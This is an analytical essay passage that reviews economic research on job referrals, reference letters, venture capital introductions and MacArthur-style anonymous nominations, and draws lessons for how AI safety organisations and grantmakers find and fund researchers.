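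Pace called the team an institutionalised whisper network that receives many secrets and can seldom act on them. In the discussion of *Notes on an investigation*, one of the team's managers agreed that it is not a police force but said it regularly uses what it hears to advise on decisions. Four of Pace's interviewees would speak to him only if he promised not to share their information with the team. Some expected that sharing it would hurt their chances of funding.

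## Referrals and reference letters in ordinary labour markets

Ben Pace's investigation of Nonlinear depended on a handful of first-hand witnesses, but economists who study hiring have much larger samples. Some have followed thousands of applicants through a company's personnel records. Others have acted as employers themselves and hired everyone who met a simple standard, with or without a recommendation, to see which group did better work. Most of this research is about referrals, because companies keep records of them.

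### Who gets hired and who stays

*Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches?* (Brown, Setren and Topa, 2012) uses data on 62,127 applications for 315 jobs at an American financial company with between 2,000 and 5,000 employees. Employee referrals accounted for 6% of applicants and 29% of hires, while internet job boards accounted for 60% of applicants and 24% of hires. Roughly one in 40 referred applications led to a job, compared with one in 450 from the job boards.

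Some of that gap could arise because employees refer people for jobs that are easier to get. After allowing for differences between the jobs, Brown and colleagues found that referred applicants were still more than twice as likely as those from job boards to get an interview. Among those interviewed, referred applicants were about 40% more likely to get an offer. The records didn't include applicants' education or experience, so it's unclear how much of this was due to merit rather than insider advantage.

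In the records of 1,774 employees, referred workers started on about 2% more pay than others at the same level, but the difference had gone by the third year, and from the fifth year they earned less. They were about 15% less likely to leave in any given period, though the statistical evidence for this was fairly weak. They were promoted slightly more slowly than other workers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

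One explanation for the pay pattern is that a referral gives the employer a clearer view of the applicant. Suppose an employer sees only a noisy impression of how productive someone will be. A sensible estimate is

average + w × (impression − average),

where w is the variance of true productivity divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. If the average is 100 and an applicant looks like a 120, an employer whose noise is as large as the real differences between people should estimate 110 (w = ½). If a referral cuts the variance of the noise to a third, the estimate rises to 115 (w = ¾). Employers hire only people who look good, so the referred ones start on higher pay. Over time the employer learns how good everyone is, the unsuitable people leave, and the two groups become more alike.

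The shrinking pay gap fits this account, but the difference in turnover should have shrunk too, and it didn't. The model also doesn't explain why referred workers eventually earned less. Favouritism could explain this. If the company hired some weak candidates to please the employees who referred them, those candidates' pay would fall behind once managers noticed.

*Why the Referential Treatment?* (Pallais and Sands, 2016) lists earlier studies of performance with seemingly contradictory results. Referred workers did better than others at a call centre and worse among bank tellers. At nine firms in three industries, they were about as productive as others on most measures and left less often. All these results could be true even if a referral is always evidence in an applicant's favour, because the studies, like the mentors' evaluations at MATS, cover only people who had already been selected,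 partly on the strength of referrals.

### Hiring everyone

To get round the problem, Pallais and Sands became employers on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. They hired experienced, low-paid workers in the Philippines and asked each to refer up to three others who would do a good job, but didn't pay for referrals. They also invited a random sample of similar, unreferred workers to apply, and hired everyone from both groups who applied at $3 an hour or less. Referrals made recruiting much easier, since 68% of referred workers applied, compared with 6% of the others.

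Four months later the researchers set up a second firm, with a different name and writing style, and offered jobs to all 435 workers from one of their experiments. The referrers had no connection to this firm. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, 173 referred workers and 92 who had not been referred accepted. The job was to look at three musicians' Twitter pages every day for five days and answer ten questions about them.

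| Outcome | Referred | Not referred | Gap after allowing for CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the job | 68% | 51% | 7 points |
| Submitted each day's work | 76% | 66% | 10 points |
| Submitted it on time | 74% | 63% | 10 points |
| Accuracy | 36% | 33% | 2 points |
| Applied to continue | 82% | 62% | 12 points |

The last column compares workers with similar CVs. The gap in submitted work hardly changes, so the referrals contained information that an employer couldn't have read in a CV. Differences in CVs account for more than half of the gap in job acceptance. The estimates are imprecise, and none of the adjusted gaps quite reaches the usual standard of statistical significance.

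Referred workers were clearly more dependable, but there is little sign that they were more accurate, since the two groups' accuracy differed by three or four points, which could easily be chance. People who know a freelancer seem to know whether she will turn up, which matters a lot in this kind of work.

The economists also tested whether referred workers try harder to avoid embarrassing their friends. They sent some referrers daily reports on their friend's work and hinted that a promotion depended on it. They told other referrers that their friend's work would not affect the promotion, and told those friends that the referrer would never see their results. The friends worked about equally well in both groups. The referrers learned about the reports only after choosing whom to refer, so the experiment doesn't show whether risking their own standing would have made them choose more carefully.

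Referred workers did substantially better when paired with the person who had referred them. Each worker did one task with their own referrer and another with someone else's, in random order. In each task, the pair had to agree on a slogan for a public health or safety campaign, and each partner held a different piece of the instructions. A laboratory that hires an employee's former collaborator may therefore gain from their experience of working together, even if the employee is a poor judge of talent. The gain would be smaller if the new person joined a different team.

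### Paying for a good choice

In *Who Gets the Job Referral?* (2012), Lori Beaman and Jeremy Magruder report an experiment in Kolkata, India, on how people choose whom to refer. They recruited 561 men door to door and paid each 135 rupees, more than a typical day's income, to answer a survey and solve four puzzles with coloured swatches. They then offered each man money to come back with a male friend or relative who would be good at the puzzles. Some were offered a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, and others were offered 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 rupees that depended on how well the friend did.

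The men had reasons to bring someone other than the best candidate. A cousin who needed the money might return the favour one day. The researchers describe the choice with a simple model. Let *s* be what a man gives up by passing over the person he would most like to help, and *b* the chance that he is right about who is able. He will bring the person he thinks is able only if the bonus is larger than

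s / (2b − 1).

Suppose helping the cousin is worth 20 rupees to him. If he judges ability correctly 90% of the time, any bonus above 25 rupees will persuade him to pass over his cousin. If he is right only 60% of the time, it takes more than 100 rupees, because he will often pass over his cousin and still miss the bonus. If he is just guessing, no bonus is large enough. A fixed fee doesn't affect his choice, since he gets it whomever he brings.

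The results broadly fit the model. The size of the fixed fee did not affect whom the men brought. Men offered the 50-rupee bonus were about 8 percentage points more likely to bring a colleague and 7 points less likely to bring a relative. These are big changes, since only about one man in seven brought either under a fixed fee. But only men who had themselves done well on the puzzles brought people who did better. The less able men also switched from relatives to colleagues, but their colleagues scored no higher.

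The researchers asked the men how many of the four puzzles their friend would solve, and the average guess was an optimistic 3.5. Guesses predicted scores only among the abler men. This result was unchanged after allowing for the friend's age, education, occupation, income and scores on two standard tests, so the abler men had noticed something about their friends that these measures didn't capture.

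Just before the friend began, the researchers told both men that the referrer would get the full bonus regardless of how well the friend performed. The referrer therefore had no reason to offer his friend a share of the money for trying harder, so any improvement came from choosing better people.

However, the finding is weakened by the fact that more than a quarter of the men never came back. The researchers corrected for this using rainfall, which affected who made the trip but not how well anyone solved puzzles indoors. They got similar results by giving a score of zero to every man who failed to bring someone. When they compared only the men who returned, the bonus had no significant effect on the quality of their friends. The finding is plausible and the corrections are reasonable, but its dependence on them makes it less convincing.

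The experiments with Philippine freelancers and men in Kolkata used different comparisons. The freelancers recommended good workers without any bonus, in the sense that their friends did better than strangers invited at random. The Kolkata experiment tested whether a man could find a better worker among his friends when he was paid to. Both results can be true if the people a good worker knows are mostly decent workers and he doesn't usually bother to pick the best.

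Most companies pay employees a bonus when someone they refer is hired. One financial company paid between $500 and $4,000 if the new employee stayed more than six months. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned referral programmes to stores in a grocery chain and found that larger bonuses brought in more referrals but worse ones. METR's $21,000 referral bonus could have the same effect, though the harm from weak referrals would mostly be the time spent assessing them.

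The grocery chain's referral programmes reduced the number of workers leaving by 15%. Referred workers stayed longer, but most of the improvement came from workers who had not been referred, who stayed longer in stores with a programme than in stores without one. Friebel and colleagues think the most likely reason is that workers value being involved in hiring. An employer that looked only at its referred staff would miss most of this benefit and might wrongly conclude that its employees were excellent judges of people.

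### Men who referred men

The same method can keep out able people. For *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (2018), Beaman, Keleher and Magruder worked with a research organisation in Malawi that was recruiting survey interviewers. The organisation wanted more women, who usually made up only 15% to 20% of the interviewers it hired. It advertised with posters, tested the 816 people who came, and asked each to refer someone else. Applicants were randomly assigned to refer a man, a woman, or a person of either sex.

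Women were 38% of the people who answered the posters. When applicants could refer anyone, 30% of the people they referred were women, and the men's referrals accounted for the drop.

| | Men's referrals | Women's referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Share who were women | 23% | 43% |
| Share who qualified for the job | 53% | 43% |
| Share who were qualified women | 11% | 18% |

The men knew suitable women. Those who had to refer a woman found someone just as often as those who had to refer a man, and the women they found were about as likely to qualify. Asking more women for referrals wouldn't have solved the problem. Women referred more women, but the people they referred seemed less likely to qualify (a difference that could be chance), so the organisation would have ended up with about as many qualified women as it got from the posters.

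A bonus for referring someone who qualified didn't help women either. Men free to choose referred women 21% of the time with the bonus and 23% without it. The bonus raised the share of referrals who qualified by about 20 percentage points among men who could refer only men, but made no difference among men who had to refer a woman. Beaman and colleagues couldn't tell whether these men were worse at judging women's ability or found it harder to persuade the best women to apply.

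The people making referrals were applying for the same kind of job, so they might have avoided naming strong competitors. To test this, the researchers told some of them that candidates would be ranked against one another and others that everyone above a fixed score would qualify. They found no sign that competition led to worse referrals, though their estimates were imprecise. The result requires only that people first think of others like themselves and that one group starts with more of the jobs, so it could also apply in Berkeley or London, even though relations between men and women there differ from those in Malawi.

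The easiest lesson for an AI safety organisation to apply is to change what it asks referrers. If a recruiter asks for excellent people who have never worked in the field, or who live outside Britain and America, a referrer may suggest someone they would not otherwise have mentioned.

### Judging researchers

Employers can score freelance data work and puzzles within days, which they can't do with alignment research. If the bonus in Kolkata worked, it was because the researchers could define success in advance. A laboratory could pay a referrer when the new researcher publishes, but that would take a year or more and would reward choosing people who publish quickly. SFF tries something similar with its Speculators, but has to use other insiders' opinions instead of a score.

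The finding about able referrers probably applies to research too, and may matter more there. If a man who can't solve a puzzle can't tell which of his friends can, an administrator is unlikely to know which of two researchers chooses better questions. Popular people with many contacts are useful for finding candidates, but employers should ask someone who does the same kind of work whether a candidate is any good. The financial company's records offer some support for this, since workers referred by someone more senior were promoted faster, although the senior employee's influence could also explain that.

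A former supervisor will usually know whether a researcher finishes things and can work alone, which is close to the dependability that the freelancers could see in their friends. None of these experiments measured anything like research judgment. The nearest evidence comes from the nine firms, where referred high-tech workers produced more patents than other workers. Patents are at least a research output, but the firms had chosen to hire both groups, and engineers with good contacts may also get better projects.

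Lower turnover may matter less in research. At the financial company, the link between being referred and staying was strongest for support staff and weaker at higher levels. Also, when a researcher leaves Redwood for Apollo, the move is a loss to Redwood but perhaps not to a donor who funds both, because the researcher is still working on AI safety.

The comparison group was also much weaker on oDesk than it is at MATS or METR. Unreferred freelancers had happened to receive an invitation, and only 6% of them applied. A fellowship that rejects more than 90% of applicants can compare referred people with hundreds of strangers who badly want the place and have often prepared for months, so a referral should add less there.

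When 500 people each refer one friend, an overly generous referrer affects only one candidate, and the errors mostly cancel out. Large samples therefore hide a problem that arises in small fields, where employers share referees and one generous mentor can mislead all of them. But those employers can also learn how good the mentor's judgment is, which they couldn't do with someone who has recommended only one friend.

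### References and letters

Researchers have studied reference checks in hiring for longer than referrals, with less impressive results. In their widely cited review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put the correlation with later job performance at 0.26 for reference checks and 0.54 for work samples, in which the candidate does part of the job. If assessment scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, an employer comparing two candidates would pick the better one about 58% of the time from references alone and 68% of the time from work samples. Later researchers argued that many of the review's figures were too high, including the one for work samples, so the difference may be smaller. The figures still support Coefficient Giving's practice of setting a work test first and calling referees afterwards.

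Letters of recommendation have similar limits. Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones (2014) combined earlier studies of letters in college and graduate admissions. Letters had a weak positive relationship with students' later performance and added little to predictions from grades and test scores. They added more to predictions of who would finish the degree, which is hard to predict in other ways. Finishing a degree depends heavily on persistence, as did the freelancers' daily tasks, and a teacher or friend has had many chances to observe that trait.

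These averages combine careful letters with empty ones. A letter may be worth much more where employers have almost no other information about applicants. *The Value of Reference Letters* (Abel, Burger and Piraino, 2020) tested this in South Africa, where youth unemployment is very high and employers find it hard to judge applicants for low-skilled jobs. Adding a letter from a former employer to applications raised callbacks by 61%, with women accounting for most of the increase. In a second experiment, the researchers encouraged job seekers to get and use a letter. Among those encouraged, women got more interviews and their employment rate doubled.

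Employers used the information in the letters about applicants' skills to choose abler people, and weren't just impressed that someone had a letter. Vouching helped women in South Africa and hurt them in Malawi, probably because the recommendations reached employers in different ways. In Malawi, a woman got a referral only if someone thought of her when the organisation asked, while in South Africa she could ask a former employer for a letter and send it to any company, including one where she knew nobody.

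A newcomer to AI safety in Nairobi may have no friend at Anthropic, but she has probably had a job. Her former manager can say whether she finished difficult projects without much help, even if he can't judge whether she would make a good alignment researcher. A standard reference form like the one MATS uses would help her only if reviewers read what the manager wrote before they look at where he works.

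### When anyone can write a good application

Cover letters used to provide some evidence of ability and interest because a good one took effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how this changed on Freelancer.com, another online marketplace, after language models let applicants write such letters with almost no effort. They measured how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before the models arrived, employers were willing to pay noticeably more for a worker who had sent a tailored application, but afterwards they were not.

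Galdin and Silbert then built a model to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. Compared with the market before language models, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation, and real employers can look for other evidence. Still, the results suggest that employers had been learning a good deal about ability from written applications.

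Language models should reduce the value of references less than that of cover letters. A model can write a glowing reference in seconds, but the referee still has to put their name to it, and an employer can call the referee to ask what the applicant did when a project failed. If cover letters become useless and references don't, employers have good reason to rely more on references. Galdin and Silbert did not measure whether employers have done so.

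Such a shift would be hard on able people without contacts, who could once show their ability in a well-argued application. Work tests could be another way to show it, but a take-home test has the same problem as a cover letter if a language model can do most of it. Coefficient Giving is already redesigning its tests for this reason. A paid trial or a supervised test would cost more, but would let employers judge an unknown applicant without a recommendation from someone they trust.

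## Introductions and personal contacts in venture capital

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, usually before a company has much of a record. Like grantmakers in AI safety, investors have to judge people and ideas on little evidence, and they rely heavily on their contacts. Their results are easier to check than those of grantmakers, because economists can find out which companies later raised more money, sold shares to the public or closed.

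### How a founder reaches an investor

A founder can approach an investor with a cold pitch, such as an unsolicited email, or get a warm introduction from someone they both know. That person often asks the investor first and forwards a short summary of the company. Some investors only consider companies introduced this way. *Networking Frictions in Venture Capital, and the Gender Gap in Entrepreneurship* (Howell and Nanda, 2024) quotes Chris Sacca of Lowercase Capital, who announced, "We are no longer taking blind pitches".

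*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and Kaplan, 2019) reports a survey of 885 investors at 681 firms, conducted in 2015 and 2016. The survey included a question about the sources of the deals each firm had closed in the past year.

| Source of closed deals | All firms | Early-stage firms | Late-stage firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional network | 31% | 31% | 25% |
| The firm's own search | 28% | 23% | 42% |
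| Referral by another investor | 20% | 22% | 17% |
| Approach by the company | 10% | 12% | 7% |
| Referral by a company the firm had backed | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Analysis of data on many companies | 2% | 1% | 3% |

About 59% of deals came through contacts of some kind. Firms that had taken many companies public found their deals in much the same ways as less successful firms. Gompers and colleagues suggest that the quality of a firm's contacts may matter more than how much it uses them.

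The average firm considered about 100 companies for each deal it closed. It met the managers of 28 and investigated about five in depth, spending 118 hours on this investigation and calling ten references. An introduction therefore helps a founder most at the start, when the investor decides which companies to meet.

The survey leaves out the pitches that failed, so it can't show how much an introduction improves a founder's chances. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) includes failed pitches. It covers 8,815 companies that a small Chicago fund considered between 2015 and 2021, with data on how 6,581 of them came to the fund's attention.

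| How the fund found the company | Share of companies | Chance that the fund studied it closely |
|---|---|---|
| Its own search, including accelerators and conferences | 58% | 2.7% |
| Cold emails and referrals from personal contacts | 25% | 5.3% |
| Another investor considering the same deal | 17% | 13.5% |

A company that came through another investor was five times as likely to get a close look as one the fund had found itself. But once the fund had looked closely at a company, where the company came from made no significant difference to whether the fund invested. The records put cold emails and personal referrals in the same category, so they can't show how much worse a cold email does than a referral.

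Half of the companies suggested by other investors later raised more than $1 million, a significantly higher share than for the other two sources. Some of that money may have come from the investors who suggested them, since they were already thinking of buying shares. An introduction is a strong vouch when it comes from someone who is investing their own money, but one from an investor who has decided not to invest may do more harm than good, because the next investor will wonder why they declined.

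### Introductions as a test of the founder

Many investors also treat getting an introduction as a test. A founder has to persuade customers to buy an unfinished product and good engineers to leave safe jobs, so an investor may reasonably doubt one who can't persuade a mutual acquaintance to send an email.

Getting an introduction is much easier for some founders than for others. Suppose that, among founders with good contacts, 90% of the able ones and 70% of the rest can get one. Among founders without contacts, the figures are 20% and 5%. An introduction then multiplies the odds that a founder without contacts is able by four, but the odds for a well-connected founder by only about 1.3. An investor who requires introductions will miss 80% of the able founders without contacts and only 10% of those with them.

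Howell and Nanda used a start-up competition at Harvard Business School to find out how much access matters. In the first round, the organisers divided teams among about 15 panels of roughly six judges each. Just over half of the judges were venture capitalists, but their number varied almost randomly between panels. The researchers followed 964 students who competed between 2000 and 2015 to see who later started a venture-backed company.

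One more investor on the panel raised a man's chance of doing so by about 17%, from roughly 13% to 15%. The judges rarely invested in the companies themselves, so the benefit probably came through later conversations and introductions. The investors' advice could explain part of it, although judges from other professions had no such effect. Fifteen minutes with an extra investor made a difference even for these men, who were already at one of the best-connected business schools. Someone with fewer contacts might gain more from such a meeting, or might not know how to use it.

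Women gained nothing from having an extra investor on their judging panel. The judges had given women's ventures slightly higher private scores than men's, so open prejudice on the panels is unlikely to explain this. A survey of competitors found that men were nearly twice as likely as women to contact investors after the competition. Some women seem to have waited until they were ready to raise money, or were unsure whether getting in touch was appropriate. Investors who treat boldness in seeking contacts as a sign of ability will pass over founders who are merely more careful about other people's time.

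### What happened to 80,000 cold pitches

Companies with male founders received $35 in venture capital in 2017 for every dollar that went to companies with female founders, according to a figure cited by Stanford Graduate School of Business. The obvious explanation is that investors judge the same pitch more harshly when a woman sends it.

For *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) sent 80,000 emails about promising but invented start-ups to 28,000 investors. They randomly chose sender names that suggested a man or a woman, and a white or an Asian founder. Women received 9% more interested replies than men with identical projects, and Asian founders received 6% more than white ones.

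The result makes it hard to argue that investors immediately reject women's pitches. But the experiment ended with investors' replies, and an interested reply commits an investor to almost nothing. Investors could still treat women worse when they meet them, set a price or decide whether to invest.

Only about 10% of closed venture capital deals begin with the company approaching the investor, so treating cold emails fairly does little for founders without introductions. Howell and Nanda cite data in which women were only 16% of the founders seeking funding, close to their share of the founders who received it. Much of the gender gap therefore seems to arise before anyone reads a pitch, when people decide whether to start a company and whom to ask for help. Similarly, an AI safety funder that grades applications without names would treat applicants fairly at that stage but could still receive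 very few applications from outsiders.

### Shared backgrounds

Venture capitalists often invest in companies together. *The cost of friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016) found that they were more likely to do so if they had the same ethnic background, had gone to the same university or had worked for the same employer. Investments made by similar partners were less likely to succeed, especially at an early stage. The paper attributes this mainly to poor decisions after the investment. Perhaps people who are alike notice the same things and are slow to contradict one another.

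Repeated cooperation can also go wrong. *Getting Tired of Your Friends*, a study of the top 50 American venture capital firms, found that pairs of firms with deeper relationships had worse results, especially on deals made during market booms. AI safety funders may be in a similar position, since they now have far more money to give away than they did a few years ago.

A connection between an investor and a founder is different, since the investor can learn something about the company through it. The best evidence on such connections is fairly favourable. *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* (Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) found that in one in three American deals, a founder and a partner at the investing firm had attended the same university. Investors were about 10% more likely to choose a company with such a connection than a similar company without one. The preference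 was stronger when the founder's university was less prestigious, and when the two had studied there at the same time. This suggests that investors were using personal knowledge to judge what they couldn't learn from the CV.

When a partner left a venture capital firm, the firm became less likely to invest in founders from that partner's university, with a drop of about two thirds of the average rate. The drop appeared even when the partner had died, retired or left the industry, so a decline in the quality of the university's founders doesn't fully explain it.

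The connected companies were also 2.6 percentage points more likely to go public, compared with an average of about 6%. They did equally well if the connected partner left soon after the investment, so the advantage probably came from choosing better companies rather than helping them more. But connected companies received 18% more money on average, which may have helped some of them go public.

Even if all these choices were sound, the benefit was uneven. The share of deals with a university connection was more than twice as high for founders from universities that give preference to the children of alumni. Those universities have fewer students from poor families and fewer whose parents never went to college.

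Findings conflict on whether companies do better when investors and founders share an ethnicity. NYU Stern's *Venture Capitalists Do Better Investing in Start-Ups* reports that investors favoured founders of their own ethnicity and that those founders' companies were more successful. Bengtsson and Hsu (2012), in *Ethnic Matching in the U.S. Venture Capital Market*, found the same preference but worse results, which they thought might come from looser screening. A shared background may give an investor better information about a founder, or it may lead the investor to ask fewer questions. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the investor.

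### Pattern matching

In pattern matching, an investor looks for founders who resemble those who succeeded before. The past contains useful evidence, but investors can easily confuse the share of successful founders who have a trait with the share of people with that trait who will succeed.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 founders went to elite universities. Ten of them (2%) build a hugely successful company, and so do 95 of the other 9,500 (1%). Elite graduates are then 5% of founders and nearly 10% of the winners. An investor is right to notice this, but 95 of the 105 winners did not go to an elite university, and 98% of the elite graduates did not build such a company.

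Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used a French government survey of 121,936 new companies to measure how far investors exaggerate such patterns. They trained a statistical model on companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, using only facts an investor could have learned at the start, and tested its predictions on companies founded in 2010.

Investors' choices largely matched the model's predictions. By the model's estimate, the typical company with venture capital had better prospects of a sale or stock market listing than 83% of all the companies. But investors also backed some companies with predictably poor prospects and missed others with good ones. Male founders were 1.4 times as likely to receive money as their prospects justified. Founders in Paris were twice as likely, and graduates of elite schools three times. All three groups did succeed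 more often than other founders, but not by enough to explain how strongly investors preferred them.

Lyonnet and Stern estimate that investors would have raised their average return by 40% if they had dropped the worst half of their companies, as ranked by the model. Choosing the most promising companies in the same industries and places would have raised it by 50%. These figures depend on guesses about what investors would have earned from companies they never backed, some of which may not have wanted investors. The model's rankings also separated good companies from bad among those that did take venture capital, where this problem doesn't arise.

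Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022) describes an American study by Diag Davenport that reached a similar conclusion. Davenport compared an algorithm's predictions with investors' decisions about 16,054 companies that had been through leading accelerators and incubators. He found that up to half of the investments were "predictably bad" and that investors had given too much weight to founders' backgrounds. Jang and Kaplan point out that the commercial database behind the study shows what is known about a company today, so the algorithm may have used information that investors didn't have when they decided.

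Jang and Kaplan could avoid this problem because the Chicago fund recorded its opinions at the time. It scored each company it studied on the team, the market, the product and the prospects for further funding or a sale. A high score for the team predicted that a company would raise at least $1 million, but not that it would raise $10 million or survive. The product score was better at predicting the larger sums. Other investors may have liked the same founders, which would help a company raise its first million whether or not the founders were good.

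Companies that the fund scored highly on both product and market were more likely to raise $10 million than the companies it chose. The researchers tried several combinations of scores on a few hundred companies, so part of this advantage could be luck. The result still gives AI safety grantmakers a reason to be careful with the popular advice to fund good people and let them work out the details. Although research agendas differ from products, a grantmaker can score an agenda separately from the applicant and later check which score was more useful.

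Models that replaced investors would also rely on pattern matching, because they learn from past successes. According to HEC Paris, Maxime Bonelli found that venture capital firms that adopted AI to screen start-ups had a higher success rate but moved money away from the most innovative companies. That could be a bad trade-off for a young field such as alignment, where the best new idea may not resemble anything that has worked before.

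### The case for contacts

The Chicago fund does seem to have been good at choosing. The table covers only companies in its target region, the American Midwest.

| Fund's decision | Later raised at least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not study the company closely | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Studied it but did not invest | 61% | 15% | 5% |
| Invested | 88% | 32% | 13% |

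The fund's money contributed to the results in the last row, but it usually invested only about $100,000 in each company. The middle row is more informative because the fund invested nothing in those companies, and they still did much better than the ones it passed over at first glance. Investors can evidently recognise some quality at a very early stage, and the remaining question is how they should spend their limited time.

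Personal contacts save investors a lot of time. Suppose one in 50 introduced founders is worth backing, compared with one in 500 who pitch cold. In 50 one-hour meetings, an investor can expect to find one good company among introduced founders, but an average of only 0.1 among cold pitches. To do as well with cold pitches, the investor would have to assess each one in six minutes without missing the good one.

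The other part of the defence is that returns depend on a few big successes. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve return nothing, seven return $2 million each, and one returns $50 million, so the fund more than triples its money. A few more failures would hardly matter, but without the one big success the fund would have lost money.

Missing the $50 million company is the worst mistake the fund can make, but it may not need to search widely to do well. A fund that makes only a handful of investments a year needs to find just one or two such companies. If its contacts reliably lead it to them, it can ignore every other good founder in the country and still be very profitable. Relying on contacts can therefore make sense for each investor while leaving many good companies without money.

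### Scouts, open applications and conferences

Venture capital firms have used scout programmes to reach beyond their own contacts. The firm gives small sums to outsiders, often founders, who invest in start-ups they come across and keep part of any profit. Sequoia Capital started one in 2009, and its scouts put early money into Uber and Stripe. Those two are famous because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how the average scout does. A scout is similar to a regrantor with a share of the profits, and firms tend to choose scouts they already know, as funders do with regrantors.

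Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives start-ups money and a few months of training, lets anyone apply through an online form without an introduction. Founders who get in meet many investors at the end of the programme. But only one or two applicants in a hundred are accepted, so the competition happens earlier and is no less severe.

The Chicago fund aimed to see every start-up in the Midwest that was looking for its first venture capital. It saw about a third of those that raised such money, which is a lot for a small firm. In 2020 it found more than 1,000 companies through one online conference. Companies from its own searches made up 58% of those it considered and 30% of those it studied closely, so these searches brought in serious candidates that its contacts had not suggested.

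The Harvard competition suggests that when founders and investors are just put in the same room, the more confident founders get most of the benefit. Howell and Nanda recommend that competitions and accelerators formalise the contact, for example by giving investors information about every participant. A fellowship in AI safety could do the same by booking each fellow a short meeting with several funders, instead of relying on conversations at a party.

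### Where the comparison with grantmaking breaks down

Grantmakers in AI safety have borrowed much of the venture capital model, including scouts, small early bets and the hope that one great success will make up for many failures. The two fields are most alike in needing to judge unproven people quickly.

The biggest difference is that a grantmaker earns no financial return. A venture fund that chooses badly for long enough runs out of investors. The Chicago fund raised its fourth fund in 2024, which suggests that its investors were satisfied. A grantmaker with a loyal donor can make bad grants for just as long and never learn that they were bad.

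Grantmakers often treat later funding as a sign of success, as Manifund did when it calculated a return on its first grant to Timaeus. Investors do this too, but they can check later funding against what their investments are worth. The Chicago fund's typical investment in a company that went on to raise at least $10 million was worth three times what the fund had paid, while its typical investment in a company that raised less was worth only what the fund had paid. Nobody can make that check for a research group, because its later grants show only that other grantmakers liked it.

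Even with profits as feedback, investors correct their mistakes slowly and imperfectly. The French investors kept overrating elite graduates despite the financial incentive to stop, and professional investors lost large sums on FTX. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, the typical respondent placed their previous fund in the top quarter of the industry. The sample may have included unusually good investors, but some of them probably overestimated their performance. Grantmakers should trust their instincts even less, because they never see financial returns that could reveal their mistakes.

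Investors can also tolerate more mistakes, because they can't lose more than they invest. A grant can do harm, for instance by funding research that makes dangerous systems more capable. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants, of which one does 50 units of good, two do 25 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Together the grants achieve nothing, despite the one large success. Backing whatever excites one well-connected person is therefore riskier for a grantmaker than for an investor.

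Founders who fail to impress one investor can approach many others. Of the companies that the Chicago fund studied and turned down, 61% raised at least $1 million anyway. An alignment researcher has far fewer funders to approach, and some of them share evaluators, so one person's lack of interest can end a project.

An investor who overlooks a good company loses a profit, even if another firm funds the company and it gets built. A grantmaker who wants AI to be safe should be equally happy if another funder pays for good research, and should worry most about good researchers whom no funder has met. The time saved by relying on contacts is just as valuable to a grantmaker as to an investor, but the people left out matter more to the grantmaker.

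Grantmakers could also copy the Chicago fund's record-keeping, which is much less common than its reliance on contacts. They would note how each proposal reached them and score it before deciding whether to fund it. If proposals that came through friends scored higher but led to no better research, grantmakers would know to give less weight to friends' introductions.

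## Anonymous nominators in scientific fellowships and prizes

The MacArthur Fellows Program gives people in any field $800,000 over five years to spend as they like. Nobody can apply, and nominators suggest candidates in secret. The program tries to make it useless to seek out a backer, as start-up founders do when they look for someone to introduce them to an investor. The 20 fellows for 2026 include an organic chemist, a poet and a philosopher who studies memory and forgiveness. *The MacArthur Foundation’s ‘genius’ fellows* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many fellows are shocked to learn they have won.

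### How a nomination becomes a fellowship

The foundation's board got the idea partly from George Burch, who argued in a heart journal in 1976 that funders should free researchers from "grant applications, reviewing committees, and pressure to publish". Today's fellows write no applications or reports, though a committee reviews them without their knowledge.

The MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows* describes how fellows are chosen. Staff invite experts to serve as nominators for a few months, drawing on a long list of names suggested by board members, committee members, past nominators and others. A nominator explains why someone's work is exceptionally creative and how the award would help, and names other people who could judge the work independently. Staff do their own research and collect expert letters and samples of the work. About a dozen selectors then discuss the file. They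 may ask for more investigation, wait to see what the nominee does next, or decide not to proceed. The board approves the final list. The process takes at least nine months, and sometimes several years.

A MacArthur nomination is closer to a referral than to a decisive vouch. The nominee also needs support from other experts and from a committee whose members may never have met them. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, by contrast, one enthusiastic Recommender can be enough to secure funding. The weak point in the MacArthur process is the nominator's list of suggested evaluators. If staff rely on it heavily, the letters could come from one circle of colleagues and not be independent. Staff can look for evaluators elsewhere, but outsiders can't tell how often they do.

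The MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2010) explained that the foundation barred applications so that it could search widely and still keep the number of nominations manageable. At the time, the foundation received several hundred nominations a year. It now receives about 2,000, nearly as many as the applications MATS handled for summer 2026, but an open competition for $800,000 with no conditions would attract far more applicants.

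Changing the nominators constantly helps people with few contacts, but only to a limited extent. Suppose that each expert who knows a candidate's work has a 1% chance, in any year, of being invited to nominate and naming that candidate. Someone whose work 50 experts know has about a 40% chance of a nomination in one year and is almost certain to get one within ten. Someone known to only two experts has a 2% chance in one year and an 18% chance within ten, and someone known to none has no chance, however often the nominators change.

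### What the secrecy is for

The foundation gives two reasons for hiding the names of nominators, evaluators and selectors. People who wanted the award would otherwise flood them with requests, and experts are franker when they know that only the staff and the committee will see their comments. The first concern was also raised about naming the Future Fund's regrantors.

Secrecy should also make it harder to trade favours, because a professor can't easily ask for something in return for a nomination the nominee doesn't know about. This depends on nominators keeping quiet. The foundation asks them to, but admits that nominees occasionally find out.

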